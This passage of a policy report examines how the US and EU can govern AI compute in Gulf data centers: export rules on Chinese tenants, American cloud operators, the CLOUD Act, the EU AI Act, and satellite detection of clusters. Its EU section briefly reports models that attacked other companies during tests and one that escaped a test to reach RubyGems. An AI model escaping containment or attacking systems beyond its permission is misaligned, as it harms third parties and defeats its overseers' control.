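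False customer data would mainly protect the supplier. A chip dealer that asked the right questions, got plausible answers and kept the records could credibly say it did not know the data was false. The data center could say the same if its tenant had lied. BIS could then pursue the tenant, which might be in China, where American officials have no power to arrest anyone. The tenant would lose access to the cluster but keep any model weights it had already downloaded.

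The rule legally applies even to an operator with no American owners, staff or customers. American export law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction and prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations, but BIS is unlikely to be able to enforce either without the host government's help. The Entity List is again its more practical tool, because BIS generally refuses licences for listed companies, according to Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*.

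Business partners can act faster than BIS. Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed as a tenant in 2026, months before the Entity List decision, according to Tom's Hardware. Bridge was trying to raise about $6 billion to expand in Thailand, so it had good reason to avoid a tenant under criminal investigation. Gulf data centers that need foreign lenders and years of Nvidia deliveries also could lose more from a suspicious customer than they could earn in rent.

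The rule's effect also depends on whether BIS is willing to enforce it. Megaspeed was the first addition to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had decided against listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, partly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The New York Times has reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales to China, and that the operator of the A201 site is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. These are allegations, but the rule gives Commerce wide discretion. Because Commerce reviews applications case by case, it could approve most of those from data centers with Chinese customers and never publish the conditions.

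### Objections to the rule

Companies object most strongly to BIS's claim, in its introduction to the rule, that the 2023 control on chips "for an entity" from China always covered a data center if a Chinese company was the purchaser or used more than half of its computing. BIS advises companies that violated that control to report themselves. If BIS is right, some of the rental business in Southeast Asia was illegal from the start, possibly including Megaspeed's.

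Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable", and National Law Review mocks them. The phrase "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads it, and in 2025 the Times had mentioned the risk for services provided on behalf of Chinese companies. But BIS had told cloud companies for years that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, so anyone it prosecuted for a rental before November 2026 would have a strong defence. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it this power but which Congress has not passed.

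Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not let an operator demand the names of its customers' customers or cut off a tenant whose ownership has changed. The operator would then have to choose between breaching its contract and risking its chip supply. Companies can send BIS comments until January 19, 2027, but they have to comply in the meantime.

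China's government has long accused the United States of using national security as a pretext to hold back Chinese companies. The companies can fairly complain that they rented chips because American rules appeared to let them. Supporters of the 2026 rule reply that this apparent permission was the problem. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed an end to loopholes that China had exploited "for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

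Host governments have a different complaint, that Washington expects their help but does not always help them. Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while it asked for American assistance in tracing server shipments, and people familiar with the case told reporters that it got little. BIS then put Singapore on the list of five. Malaysia has started to act on its own. Its trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Those figures would help reveal missing chips but would not identify the customers.

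### What the rule leaves to Gulf companies

Section 744.24 restores some of the control over Chinese tenants in the Gulf that the United States probably gave up when G42 stopped needing licences in July 2026. It also applies to Humain, QAI and American companies with data centers in the region.

But the rule depends on who the customer is. If G42 trains a model for itself on its own chips, it can use the whole cluster for as long as it likes, and section 744.24 sets no limit on the model's size or abilities. The same is true for a Saudi ministry or a company from India. BIS no longer controls the model's weights either, since it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

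The rule could still affect a Gulf company because of where its customers are. Iraq and Lebanon are obvious markets for an Arabic model, and both are in group D:5. If a Saudi developer rents 1,000 H100s in Riyadh and supplies its model to a bank in Baghdad, Holland & Knight's reading suggests that the data center may need a licence. BIS has not explained whether an ordinary subscription counts as providing a model, or whether a developer that publishes its weights provides them to everyone who downloads them.

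## American operators of foreign data centers

A data center's operator usually knows more about its customers than any chip supplier does, and it can cut off their access within minutes. If the operator is American, the US government can give it orders even when the data center is abroad, but existing laws cover only some of the orders the government might want to give. American companies run roughly half of the data center capacity outside the United States, measured by investment. In November 2026, President Trump threatened to tax these companies for building abroad.

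### Who runs the world's data centers

In 2024, Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries for data centers, supercomputers and cloud projects. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each country and read the sources it found. Where it found nothing clear, they searched Google and trade databases. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. Because they asked about "sovereign compute projects", they may have missed many ordinary commercial sites.

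Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or sold cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. Few projects publish their number of chips, so they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. Counting every project equally would have given a ministry's server room the same weight as a billion-dollar campus. The measure is rough because construction costs differ between countries and large buyers get discounts. Many projects also did not publish their cost.

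| Operator | Projects | Value | AI projects | AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

On these figures, the average American-run project was worth about four times as much as the average of the rest. Chinese companies ran most of their 5% inside China. Their projects elsewhere made up 1% of the total value.

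The American share could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the unidentified operators is American, to 84%, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, American companies ran about 75% by value.

Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim authority over 76% of the world's computing. They add the 54% that is on American soil to 48% of the remaining 46%. The result is probably too precise, because the 54% comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, which belong to the largest cloud companies, while the 48% is a share of announced investment in all kinds of projects.

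The dataset also probably overstates the American share, because China and some other governments under-report their computing. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before anyone had announced Stargate UAE, Humain or QAI. At Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion, Stargate UAE alone would equal about a tenth of the value in the dataset.

### What Washington can order an operator to do

Richardson and colleagues think operators may be the second most far-reaching American means of influencing AI abroad, after chip controls. An order to an operator also affects the use of chips delivered years ago. They suggest that operators could keep records, check whether AI companies honour their commitments on computing, and enforce regulations, and American law supports some of these roles.

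The US government has the most power to make an operator cut off a customer. Sanctions law forbids American companies from serving anyone on the Treasury Department's blacklist, in any country. The export rules also require Americans to get a licence before supporting certain foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services, even when no American goods are involved. BIS warned in May 2025 that such support could include helping to train an AI model.

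These laws cover only particular customers and uses. If an Indian company trained a very large model for ordinary business purposes at an American-run site in the Gulf, the US government would have no obvious legal basis for stopping it. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over remote use of controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, but it was still in the Senate on November 22, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

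The rules on record-keeping and customer checks have more gaps. Companies must keep records of controlled exports for five years and avoid sanctioned customers. Since November 2026, chip suppliers have also had to ask data centers about Chinese tenants. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

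Commerce does not appear to have finished that rule. The part about training came from an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. No federal rule now seems to require operators to report large training jobs, although such reports would probably be the most useful information they could give the government about a foreign cluster.

American cloud companies often work abroad through local subsidiaries. American sanctions on Iran and Cuba bind these subsidiaries directly, but most other American sanctions programmes do not. In practice, an order to the parent is usually enough if its engineers control the accounts and software.

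Operators can act quickly on a foreign government's sanctions, and can face a challenge in local courts almost as quickly. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner, though India had not. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

### The CLOUD Act and a host state's law

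The United States has gone furthest with its claims over data that American companies store abroad. In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on its servers in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 a federal appeals court agreed that the law did not cover emails stored abroad. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule on the case. The act requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

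Suppose American investigators suspect that a foreign company has stolen chip designs and is keeping them on machines it rents from Oracle in Abu Dhabi:

1. The investigators persuade a judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime, and the judge issues a warrant.
2. Oracle checks whether it controls the files. If the customer encrypted them and alone holds the keys, Oracle can supply only unreadable data.
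3. Oracle's lawyers find that handing over the files would break Emirati law.
4. The CLOUD Act lets a provider challenge a warrant because of such a conflict, but only if the other country has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Britain and Australia have one. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar do not appear to.
5. Oracle can still ask the judge to weigh the UAE's interests under older principles of respect for foreign law. American courts often order disclosure anyway.

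Oracle would then have to break one country's law. Because the American court can fine the parent company, Oracle would most likely obey it and try to settle the matter with Abu Dhabi.

The files could presumably include model weights. But the CLOUD Act is a tool for criminal investigations, and it does not let the government stop a training run, delete a model or demand regular reports on customers. Richardson and colleagues expect the US would have to negotiate any broader use of operators with the host countries, as it did over data after the Act passed.

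The Act has also given foreign governments a reason to avoid American operators. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not rule out giving French data to American authorities without France's consent. A Gulf ministry with sensitive records has the same reason to choose a local operator.

### Who runs what in the Gulf

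At several Gulf sites, one company runs the building and another runs the computers. The company that runs the computers matters more when an order concerns a customer.

| Site | Building | Computers | American operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Probably Khazna | OpenAI and Oracle | Yes |
| Amazon's cloud regions in the UAE and Bahrain, damaged in the war | Amazon | Amazon | Yes |
| Core42's cloud in the UAE | Probably Khazna | Core42 | No |
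| Humain's cloud in Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | No |
| Oxagon, first 100 MW | DataVolt | Nebius, for half | No |
| Planned sites in Qatar for up to 200,000 chips | Not announced | American companies, not named | Yes |
| QAI's planned sites in Qatar | Not announced | Probably QAI | No |

American companies also run ordinary cloud sites across the region, including Microsoft's in the UAE and Qatar, Google's in Doha and Dammam, and Oracle's in Jeddah and Riyadh.

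Most of the new computing in the UAE and Qatar should have American operators. Under the reported UAE quota, four-fifths of the chips would go to American companies, most likely those on the list of approved buyers. In Qatar the share would be up to two-thirds. Both shares are higher than the 56% American share, by value, that Richardson and colleagues found for AI projects outside the United States. In Saudi Arabia, by contrast, Humain holds the main chip licence and runs its own cloud.

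If the US government learned that a tenant at Stargate UAE was training a model for a hostile military, it could order Oracle and OpenAI to close the tenant's accounts, which would end the training that day. The UAE could object, and G42's engineers could eventually wipe the machines and restart them with other software, but by then the tenant would have lost time and possibly its unfinished model.

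At a Humain site, the US government would have to ask the Saudi government for help. The US could threaten to withhold chips or put Humain on the Entity List, and Humain might well comply at once, because it needs far more chips than it has. But Humain could also stall, and since a training run may take only a couple of months, a few weeks of diplomacy could give the tenant enough time to finish and download the weights.

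Nebius falls between these cases. It is a Dutch company, but it has American data centers and its shares trade on Nasdaq, so American courts could probably enforce a CLOUD Act warrant against it. The US government would have less authority to decide which customers it serves at Oxagon.

American authority over operators also depends on whether the Gulf states remain willing to host them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that sell "sovereign" AI with the American and British oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the last century. Those oil companies held exclusive rights over large areas, which weakened the host governments' control of their own territory, until the governments nationalised the industry. The paper acknowledges that oil companies came to buy a local resource, while AI companies say they are bringing one.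 This difference probably makes a takeover less attractive now. An oil field kept producing after its foreign owners left, but a seized cluster would be outdated in a few years, and its new owner would need American permission to buy a replacement.

### The threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, Trump said that American companies building AI data centers in other countries would face "a tremendous tax" (Associated Press, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, 2026). It was unclear whether he meant a ban or a charge, because he said both that the United States would not allow such projects and that companies could go ahead if they paid (Mollman, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, 2026). He singled out a proposed data center in Finland as one he would not permit.

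Trump gave no rate or starting date for the tax, and said he had not yet told his officials about it. He also did not say whether it would apply to existing sites, according to Business Today's *‘Tremendous tax’: Trump threatens penalties to block US firms*. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he still had not discussed the plan with Trump (NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*).

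The administration has offered several reasons. Trump said that "China will take all of them", apparently meaning the data centers, and argued that the facilities and their jobs should stay in America. He also blamed earlier presidents for letting chipmaking move abroad. Bessent saw the main concern as a large transfer of technology overseas, and likewise compared it to US dependence on foreign chip factories.

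The comparison with chipmaking is partly sound. If American developers trained their best models in the Gulf, a missile strike or a government decision in Abu Dhabi could interrupt their work. The argument about China is weaker, because an American operator has more to lose than a local one from secretly serving a Chinese customer. International Business Times UK notes that Trump gave no specific evidence that a ban would keep advanced computing from China.

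A tax could increase or reduce American authority, depending on where the computing went. According to Richardson and colleagues, American-run data centers abroad hold about 22% of the world's capacity. If all of that capacity moved to the United States, American authority would increase, because Washington has more power over a data center in Texas than over an American company in Abu Dhabi. If local companies took over the data centers instead, the share of world capacity under American authority would fall from 76% to 54%. Washington would still control the supply of new chips to those sites, but it could no longer order their operators to cut off a customer.

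Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued on television that most data centers abroad could not move because they provide cloud services, which have to be near their users. "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey," he said. Microsoft has an obvious interest in saying so, since it plans to spend $17.5 billion in India alone by 2029. But Bragg's *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (2026) includes a comment by Ina Fried of Axios, who points out that various laws also require companies to process data in a particular country or region. A broad tax on overseas data centers would therefore probably shift much of this business to foreign operators.

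The Gulf states are unusually well placed to replace American companies because they have the money and their own AI companies, including G42, Humain and QAI. The National reports that the threat could speed up the development of home-grown AI there. Ammar Alali, who runs the Saudi cooling company Strataphy, said it would be "fantastic news" if restrictions also hit his American competitors, though he did not expect them to go that far.

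Trump may not be able to impose the tax. Congress has the power to tax, Bragg notes, and Trump did not say whether he would ask it to act. He could more easily use the export rules, since BIS can refuse chips for many foreign sites. To stop American companies in the UAE, however, BIS would have to change the UAE's approved list. Companies would also struggle to move all their foreign data centers to the United States. Bragg reports that American voters backed limits on data centers in 52 of 53 ballot measures in 2026. The day before Trump's remarks, the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, but the bill would not remove local opposition.

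A broad tax seems unlikely, especially since the Commerce Department approved chips for American-operated sites in Qatar three days after the threat. A limit on training the most advanced models abroad is more plausible. Smith said there was room to discuss keeping that training in the United States. Such a limit would address Bessent's concern without driving American cloud companies out of foreign markets.

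## The EU AI Act and models trained outside Europe

The American measures described so far apply where a chip, model or operator has some link to the United States. The European Union designs few of the chips and runs few of the large clusters, but it has about 450 million consumers, so its AI Act binds anyone who offers AI to them, much as EU safety rules apply to toys made in China. The Act covers a model trained in Abu Dhabi once somebody offers it in Europe, and hardly applies to it otherwise.

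The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the rules on models since August 2026. It has sent questions to more than 30 companies but does not appear to have fined any of them.

### What counts as offering a model in Europe

Article 2 of the Act covers providers that place general-purpose AI (GPAI) models on the EU market, wherever those providers are based. The provider is normally the developer. The Act applies regardless of where the model was trained or who owns the chips.

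The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the law firm Freshfields' summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists cloud services, chatbots, phone apps and public download sites as ways to place a model on the market. A model that a company uses only internally can also count if that use is essential to a service it sells or affects the rights of people in the EU.

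A developer's model can also reach the EU market through another company. Suppose an Emirati company releases a model at home and a French company builds it into a product. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the model then counts as placed on the EU market, normally with the Emirati company as its provider. The Emirati company can avoid this by explicitly excluding distribution in the EU, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. The French company would then probably become responsible for the model. Meta's Llama 4 licence has a similar exclusion, which gives companies based in the EU no right to use the models that handle images.

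A wider rule applies to AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. It covers foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024) contrasts this rule with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which covers foreign companies if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior. If an airline in Dubai used a chatbot to settle refund claims from passengers in Paris, the AI Act could apply even if nobody had sold the chatbot in Europe.

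### The duties and the two thresholds

European Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. The developer can try to rebut this, and the Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in the same category if it is similarly capable.

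| Duty of the provider | Ordinary model | Open-source model | Above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and customers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission | No | No | Yes |
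| Testing the model and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The open-source column is for models below 10^25 FLOP. Above that, publishing the weights does not exempt the developer from anything in the table.

The cybersecurity duty could give the EU some say over a data center in the Gulf. The duty covers both the model and its physical infrastructure, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. If a developer trained a model of this size at Stargate UAE and sold it in Europe, the Commission could ask how the Abu Dhabi site protects the weights.

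A foreign provider has to appoint a representative in the EU before putting its model on the market there. The representative keeps the documentation, answers the Commission's questions, and must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the Act. This gives the Commission a contact in Europe but not much to seize, because fines for breaking the model rules fall on the provider, not the representative.

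### Fines, inspections and exclusion from the market

The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces the rules on models. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for a company with a turnover below €500 million.

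The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office more powers over systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Officials can enter offices, copy records and seal rooms, but only at premises in the EU. An inspection in Abu Dhabi would need the UAE's consent.

The Commission might also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets. It can, however, restrict a model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn, as Soares (2026) notes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

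### What applies now and what the EU has postponed

The Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over models. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have two extra years to comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

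| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Chatbots must identify themselves, and deepfakes need labels | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on models released before August 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
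| High-risk systems, for example in hiring or education | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

### The first questions to foreign developers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One set covered security, outside testing and monitoring, and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in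 informal talks with the AI Office.

The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later named OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had admitted that their models attacked other companies during tests. No Gulf developer seems to have been named publicly.

The requests could lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Commission does not appear to have announced formal proceedings against either. It did open a formal investigation into X in January 2026 under a different law, the Digital Services Act, over sexual images made with its Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's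 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have appointed a representative and either signed its voluntary code of practice or found another way to comply. Mätzler's company represents foreign developers in the EU, so it deals with the AI Office directly, but it also benefits if developers believe the rules are strict.

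The Commission has already found one apparent breach. Soares reports that OpenAI did not file a required report about a May 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The reporting duty already applied, but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

The AI Office may have too few people to check many foreign developers closely. It has around 125 staff (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*), and the unit that evaluates models has 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the research group Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise models.

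American export controls can also delay EU testing of AI models. The New Indian Express reports that the EU had to wait months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted this could happen again. If the US Commerce Department issued a similar order for a model running in Abu Dhabi, the EU might be unable to examine a product already on sale to Europeans.

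### Does the Act apply before a model goes on sale?

The models in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were still in testing, which raised the question of whether the Act applies at that stage. This question matters even more for Gulf developers. The Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could enforce the Act against any provider from the testing phase if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

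Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, since the Act is a product law built around concepts such as placing something on the market.

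The wording of Article 2 favors the lawmakers, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the Commission also has an argument, because at least one duty begins before release. According to its FAQ, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

The Commission's reading is plausible for OpenAI, which already sells models in Europe and will presumably sell the next one there too. The Commission would have a much weaker case against a Gulf institute that had never offered a model in the EU. If that institute's model escaped from a test in Abu Dhabi and broke into a French company's computers, French prosecutors could probably do more under ordinary hacking laws than the Commission could under the AI Act.

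### One Abu Dhabi model by three routes

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It trained the model on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips at a time, but does not seem to have said which country they were in. The model has 180 billion parameters, and TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

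6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That makes Falcon 180B a general-purpose model, with training compute at 38% of the threshold for systemic risk. A successor could easily exceed that threshold. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the first phase of Stargate UAE could repeat Falcon 180B's training run in about ten and a half hours.

#### Sold in the EU

If TII sold access to Falcon to companies in Germany, it would need technical documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data and a representative in the EU. Because it released the model before August 2025, it would have until August 2027 to comply. It would have to comply immediately for any new model, and would have the extra duties if the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

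The Commission could fine TII. The maximum would probably be €15 million, since a research institute is unlikely to have a turnover above €500 million. Collecting a fine from a foreign government body could be difficult. If a German company built a hiring tool on Falcon, the company would be responsible for the tool under the high-risk rules that start in December 2027.

#### Released as open weights

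TII published Falcon's weights on a public download site, which counts as placing the model on the EU market even if TII earns nothing from it. If the licence qualified for the open-source exemption, TII would only need the copyright policy and the summary of training data. But Falcon 180B's licence requires companies to get separate permission to offer the model as a hosted service. Under the Commission's guidelines, that restriction probably rules out the exemption, which would leave TII with the same duties as if it sold the model. K2 Think, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, has a standard open-source licence that should qualify.

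The Commission could again fine TII, and it could ask download sites to block the model in Europe, though not recall existing copies.

#### Used only inside the Gulf

If TII had kept Falcon for Emirati ministries, it would have had no duties under the Act and the Commission could not have fined anyone. The same would be true of a model a thousand times larger. The Act would apply only if a system built on the model produced output for use in the EU, as in the airline example. Even then, the rules on systems would apply to the airline and the chatbot's supplier, and would not require anyone to test the underlying model for systemic risks.

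### What Europe got from DeepSeek

DeepSeek shows how a developer with no European office may respond to European regulators. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app was no longer available in Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

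In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to bring its transfers of personal data to China into line with EU law or withdraw its apps. DeepSeek did neither, and in June Kamp reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content, leaving the two American companies to decide whether to remove them.

DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which opened a case in June 2025 because the company did not clearly warn users that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding promises to improve the warnings.

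All three cases relied on data protection or consumer law, so they are only indirect evidence about the AI Act. But they suggest that a foreign company may make a small change, such as adding a warning, for the sake of market access. DeepSeek did not make the much larger change of storing European users' data outside China when Kamp asked.

The cases also show that regulators depend on intermediaries such as Apple and Google, which have large businesses in Europe and cannot claim to be outside its jurisdiction. Their app stores could not stop anyone in Italy from downloading DeepSeek's published weights, though a European company that runs the model on its own servers at least sends no data to China.

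Regulators would probably find a Gulf state institute easier to deal with than DeepSeek, because the UAE wants good relations with Europe and its institutes want international recognition. But no case has tested this yet.

### Ways around the Act

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) list ways companies could follow the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. They include only tactics that would make economic sense, and cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models. Most of their examples are hypothetical or come from other areas of law, because companies had little experience with the Act when the paper was written.

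One tactic for avoiding the Act is to have a person handle the AI's output before anything reaches the EU. A recruiter in Dubai could use a model to rank job applicants, then pick the top five and send their names to a client in Milan. The recruiter could argue that only a human decision had reached the EU. The Act's introduction is meant to prevent this by covering output that is intended for use in the EU, but according to the paper, the argument might still work. A regulator would probably reject it if the recruiter simply passed on the model's ranking.

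A company could also train its model outside Europe to avoid EU copyright law. The Act requires a copyright policy from every provider on the EU market, and its introduction says the place of training does not matter. But the introduction to an EU law is not binding by itself, and Yew and colleagues consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training abroad. A developer in Riyadh could therefore write the required policy and still dispute that it needed European authors' permission to train on their work.

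The exemption for models used solely for scientific research might appeal to TII and other institutes. The Act does not clearly exclude commercial research from the exemption, according to the paper, so a company could label a project as research and later move the results into a product. The company's claim to the exemption would be hard to defend once the product was on sale in Europe.

Developers can also stay below the 10^25 FLOP threshold, which, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, counts only training compute. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model reasons for longer or tries each problem many times. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but it first has to learn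 what the model can do.

### How much the European market can shape

Supporters of the Act expect it to influence developers well beyond Europe. A company usually tests a model for dangerous abilities and secures its weights only once, so work done to satisfy the EU also benefits customers in Riyadh. The Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed its code of practice. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argues that the Act puts Europe "in the position to shape global efforts" to regulate AI.

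The Act probably does influence the large American developers, which have too many European customers to leave the market. But some of them would have done much of the required testing anyway, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Developers can also limit many changes, such as labels and warnings, to Europe, or release a model there later than elsewhere.

The EU has far less influence over a developer that doesn't need Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that a company should of course not put a system on the market if it considers it very dangerous, cash.ch reports. A Gulf government could follow that advice and still keep a dangerous model for its own use. The AI Act would then give the EU no means to object, whereas the American controls on model weights claimed authority over some models wherever their developers used them. The Act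 most affects developers that want to sell openly to Europeans, and they may not be the most worrying ones.

### American state laws and the Manchester Compact

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also regulate developers regardless of where they trained their models. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, for models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

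Falcon 180B was trained with about 4% of the computing needed for these laws to apply, so neither would cover it. They might cover a future model from G42 or Humain if the company offered it in those states. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be at least 3% of its annual revenue.

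On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", in which states would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office. This approach would not depend on sales. A Gulf government that joined and kept its promises could apply these principles to a model that never left the country, because it has authority over the cluster.

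The compact is still a proposal, and President Trump firmly opposes regulating the AI industry. Britain plans to pursue it through its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Saudi Arabia is a member of the G20, but the UAE and Qatar are not, so Britain would have to bring them in separately.

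## Finding and checking a cluster in another country

These laws work only if the governments behind them can find out what is happening in buildings they do not control. A foreign government can almost certainly find a cluster of several hundred megawatts. Checking that exported chips are still inside is harder, and satellite images and location checks reveal little about what the chips are computing.

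### Whether a large cluster exists

Frontier-scale data centers use too much power and land to hide, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). Commercial satellites can photograph a site from the time the land is cleared, and analysts can make a first estimate of its capacity from the buildings. Substations and power lines set an upper limit on that capacity, unless the site generates its own electricity. Nearly all of the power becomes heat, so analysts can also estimate capacity by counting the fans and chillers outside the buildings and working out how much heat they can remove.

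Epoch AI gives no margin of error for its estimates of Stargate UAE, but there are several likely sources of error:

- Operators install spare cooling units. If a quarter of the units are spares, an analyst who counts them all will overestimate the power by a third.
- Data centers draw less than their full capacity on average.
- By the formula given earlier, 200 MW of IT power can run about 157,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects newer chips worth 253,000 H100-equivalents, but the building would look the same from above.
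- Photographs go out of date, like the year-old image behind Epoch AI's estimate.

An outside estimate of a site's power could therefore easily be wrong by a third, and an estimate of its computing capacity by a factor of two. Such errors hardly matter for finding a large cluster, because an inspector only needs to know where to go. They matter more if a law or licence depends on the exact number of chips.

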